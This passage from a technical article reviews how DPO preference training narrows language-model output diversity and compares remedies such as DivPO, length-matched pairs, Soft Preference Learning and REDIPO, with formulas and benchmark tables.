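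A further round of DPO can also narrow a model that has finished post-training. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, trained three such models on pairs with a large gap in reward. They counted distinct answers in ten samples on NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts. The count fell from 5.2 to 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from 5.6 to 5.2 for OLMo 3 7B, within the margin of error, and stayed at 2.6 for Qwen3 4B. When asked to name a combat sport, the Llama model answered "boxing" in eight of ten samples before this training and in all ten afterwards.

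### When narrowing is wanted

Much of a base model's variety comes from responses nobody wants. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave 8.8 distinct answers in ten samples, but it met every requirement in only 9% of prompts in IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as a minimum length. The post-trained version did so in 74%. The base model also complied with 53% of harmful requests, compared with 23% after post-training.

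Narrowing can also correct for labelling errors, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset used in the paper's chat experiments, and much of this disagreement may be random. If everyone slightly prefers A but some people mislabel the pair, a policy that usually gives A reflects their preferences well. If 45% of people really want B, the same policy serves them badly. To distinguish these cases, the developer can ask the same people to relabel some pairs a few weeks later. Random errors will often change, while real differences in taste should mostly persist.

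### DivPO

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes which responses form the pair. It chooses a rare response among the good ones and rejects a common response among the poor ones. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model.
2. Put every response with a reward of at least $r_{\max}-\rho\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ in the chosen set, and every response with a reward of at most $r_{\min}+\rho\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ in the rejected set.
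3. Pair the rarest response in the chosen set with the most common one in the rejected set.

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the pool, and $\rho$ sets how much quality the developer will give up for variety. At $\rho=0$, the method pairs the best response with the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues tried measuring rarity by the response's probability under the model, by how often its words appear in the pool, and by a language model's rating.

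The four blue-sky explanations from the start scored 2.1, 1.8, 1.7 and 0.1. At $\rho=0.25$, the chosen set includes every response that scores at least 1.6, so the first three qualify. If the third suggests the milk-and-torch experiment and the other two give the usual explanation, DivPO uses the third as the chosen response. Best-against-worst selection would use the first and reinforce the usual explanation.

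In the persona task, all valid outputs had the same reward, so DivPO paired rare valid outputs with common valid ones. It also paired some valid outputs with invalid ones to preserve the format. The share of distinct values rose to 45.0% offline and 54.1% online. The headline figure of 45.6% more diverse persona attributes is the percentage-point difference between online DivPO and online DPO.

The other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, is how many more different words DivPO produced than DPO when the model wrote five keywords for a story title. This was at $\rho=0.3$, with a reward 6.4% lower than DPO's. When Llama turned the keywords into full paragraphs, DivPO at $\rho=0.1$ still gave more varied stories than DPO at similar quality.

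Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on 10,000 real user prompts, with 32 sampled responses per prompt, and evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2. Lengths in the table are relative to the original model's.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Different words in 32 responses | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 1,393 | 100% |
| DPO | 41.3% | 995 | 72% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.1$ | 42.7% | 1,181 | 75% |
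| DivPO, $\rho=0.2$ | 44.1% | 1,178 | 69% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.3$ | 41.7% | 1,327 | 75% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.4$ | 42.3% | 1,455 | 81% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.5$ | 31.3% | 1,910 | 147% |

DPO reduced the number of different words by 29%, but it also made the responses 28% shorter, so length may explain much of that fall. Length doesn't explain DivPO's advantage over DPO, because at $\rho=0.3$ DivPO's responses were only 4% longer than DPO's but contained 33% more different words. Given standard errors of about 1.4 points on the simple win rates, DivPO seems to have kept DPO's quality up to $\rho=0.4$ and lost it at 0.5.

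DivPO can also favour rare responses that the reward model overrates, so it is worth reading a sample of the chosen ones.

### Matching the lengths

DivPO's measure of rarity can also bias length. A response's total log-probability falls with every extra token, so long responses count as rare, which may be why the responses grew so much at $\rho=0.5$. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite bias with an entropy score for diversity. Its version of DivPO chose stories that were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected, even though each story was only supposed to be five sentences long.

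They therefore built pairs of nearly equal length. A model wrote a short story containing three given words, then redrafted it under extra instructions designed to avoid its usual phrasing. The redraft became the chosen response and the first draft the rejected one, if the pair met four conditions:

- The redraft's quality score was at least the median for first drafts.
- Its quality score was higher than its own first draft's.
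- Its diversity score was higher than its own first draft's.
- The two differed in length by no more than five words.

Deshpande and colleagues kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest gains in entropy from 200,000 pairs of drafts per model, and trained each model on them with DPO. In 100 personas generated by Llama 3.1 8B, the share of distinct cities rose from 33% to 42%, first names from 65% to 69% and occupations from 41% to 49%. Their version of DivPO lowered all three by 2 to 4 percentage points. For OLMo 2 7B, occupations rose from 52% to 61% but cities fell from 31% to 27%. With only 100 personas per model, the smaller changes may be due to chance.

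Scores on a task that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects hardly changed. The reward model's score for creative writing fell slightly for Llama and rose slightly for both OLMo models. The models also wrote longer stories after training, even though the stories within each pair matched in length. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the data contained too many pairs of long stories, so a developer should check the overall distribution of lengths as well as the difference within each pair.

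### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues change the loss instead of the pairs. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi).$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the policy gives responses that the reference policy finds unlikely. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Ordinary preference training gives both the same weight, $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight $\alpha$, which leads to this loss for a preference pair:

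$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

With $\alpha=\beta$, this is the DPO loss. If a share $p$ of people prefer one of two responses, the optimal policy gives that response with weight

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives both equally often. At $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. At $\alpha=1$, it gives that response 80% of the time, matching people's preferences.

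Slocum and colleagues trained for a single round, but their formula also shows what would happen over several. Let $L_k$ be the logarithm of the odds of A over B after $k$ rounds, and $\Delta$ the gap in reward. If each round's policy becomes the next reference,

$$L_{k+1}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}L_k+\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}.$$

In the opening example, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.2$, A's share rises from 50% to 73%, 82% and 85% over three rounds and levels off at about 88%. With DPO, it reaches 99.8% by the third round. Whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, A's odds approach a limit, because each round also flattens the reference policy.

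That flattening affects bad responses too. If the reference policy gives a good response 10,000 times as often as a nonsensical one, setting $\alpha$ to twice $\beta$ reduces that ratio to 100, before the reward has any effect. In theory, the resulting policy is the same as applying a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ to whole responses from the DPO policy. This keeps the responses in the same order of likelihood, whereas ordinary temperature may change the order because it rescales the probabilities at every token.

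Slocum and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, the model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. Sampling from the DPO model at temperature 1.4 gave more variety but also strings of non-words. Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha/\beta=2$ varied the names and relationships with far fewer such errors. It also gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In six of the nine, it also beat top-p, min-p and top-k sampling.

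For maths, the benefit of Soft Preference Learning depended on difficulty. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher sampling temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Concentrating on the most likely method works well when that method is usually right, but wastes repeated attempts when it is wrong.

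### Bringing back the base model's answers

If post-training has almost eliminated an idea from a model's samples, no way of pairing those samples will bring it back reliably. Samuel and colleagues therefore take additional candidates from the base model. Their method, REDIPO, works as follows:

1. Draw 16 responses per prompt from the base model and 16 from the post-trained model.
2. Have the post-trained model rewrite each base response in its own style while keeping the content.
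3. Remove unsafe responses and those that score well below the post-trained model's average for the prompt.
4. Give each remaining response a diversity score equal to one minus its embedding similarity to the most similar other response.
5. Form pairs from responses with similar rewards and choose the one with the higher diversity score. Keep the 25% of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity.

The rewriting makes it harder for the policy to learn to recognise a response's source, but it didn't always preserve the content. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that 28 for OLMo, 26 for Llama and 21 for Qwen kept the topic at least partly. Several of Qwen's original responses were empty or incoherent.

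The method also discards much of its data. Llama's 175,648 responses yielded 15,957 pairs, from 1,925 of the 5,535 prompts. Samuel and colleagues trained each post-trained model on its own pairs with DPO, updating only a small set of added weights. The table gives the number of distinct answers in ten samples.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Further DPO | DivPO | REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
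| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

REDIPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. On the combat-sport prompt, ten samples from the REDIPO version of Llama included five different sports. Using a system prompt to ask the post-trained models for unusual answers helped much less. It raised Qwen's count to 3.8 and barely raised Llama's.

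Compliance with harmful requests fell slightly for all three models, within the margin of error. Llama's IFEval score fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's MT-Bench score fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Each result comes from a single training run.

Tests on OLMo show that pair selection was essential. The count was only 5.8 with random pairs from the same filtered pool, and 6.6 without the rewriting step. But none of these tests left out the base model's answers, so they don't show how much those answers contributed to the gain. Deshpande and colleagues obtained varied candidates by asking the same model to redraft, which could be a useful comparison.

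DivPO's poor result here may not contradict Lanchantin and colleagues' findings, because the tests differ. Lanchantin and colleagues counted distinct words and attributes, whereas NoveltyBench counts answers that differ in substance. Samuel and colleagues also trained their own version of DivPO on different prompts and measured rarity by length-normalised probability. Deshpande and colleagues' version brought little gain either, so a developer should test DivPO on the intended task before relying on the original results.

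### Does the extra variety help the next round?

All four remedies increased the variety of the trained model's responses in at least some tests, but none of the studies examined whether that variety makes a further round of preference training more effective. Deshpande and colleagues trained for one round and call for a study of several rounds, citing evidence that repeated training on a model's own outputs can steadily reduce diversity.

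Online DivPO comes closest, because it kept drawing candidates from an increasingly varied policy. It produced more varied personas than offline DivPO, but their quality scores were almost the same (0.141 online and 0.139 offline). *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* reports that, across 12 models, the diversity of a model's solutions correlated strongly with a measure of its reasoning potential. That evidence is indirect, since the models may differ in other ways and the work concerns reinforcement learning for reasoning.

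Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that more varied candidates can make preferences much easier to learn. They got that variety by changing the prompt, which a developer can also do in later rounds, even if the policy has narrowed.

To test whether more varied responses help in later rounds, a developer could train one copy of a model with DPO and another with DivPO, then give both a second round of ordinary DPO with the same prompts, judge and number of labels. If the DivPO copy improves more in the second round, its greater variety may have helped. The two copies should be of similar quality before that round, because a weaker model has more room to improve.
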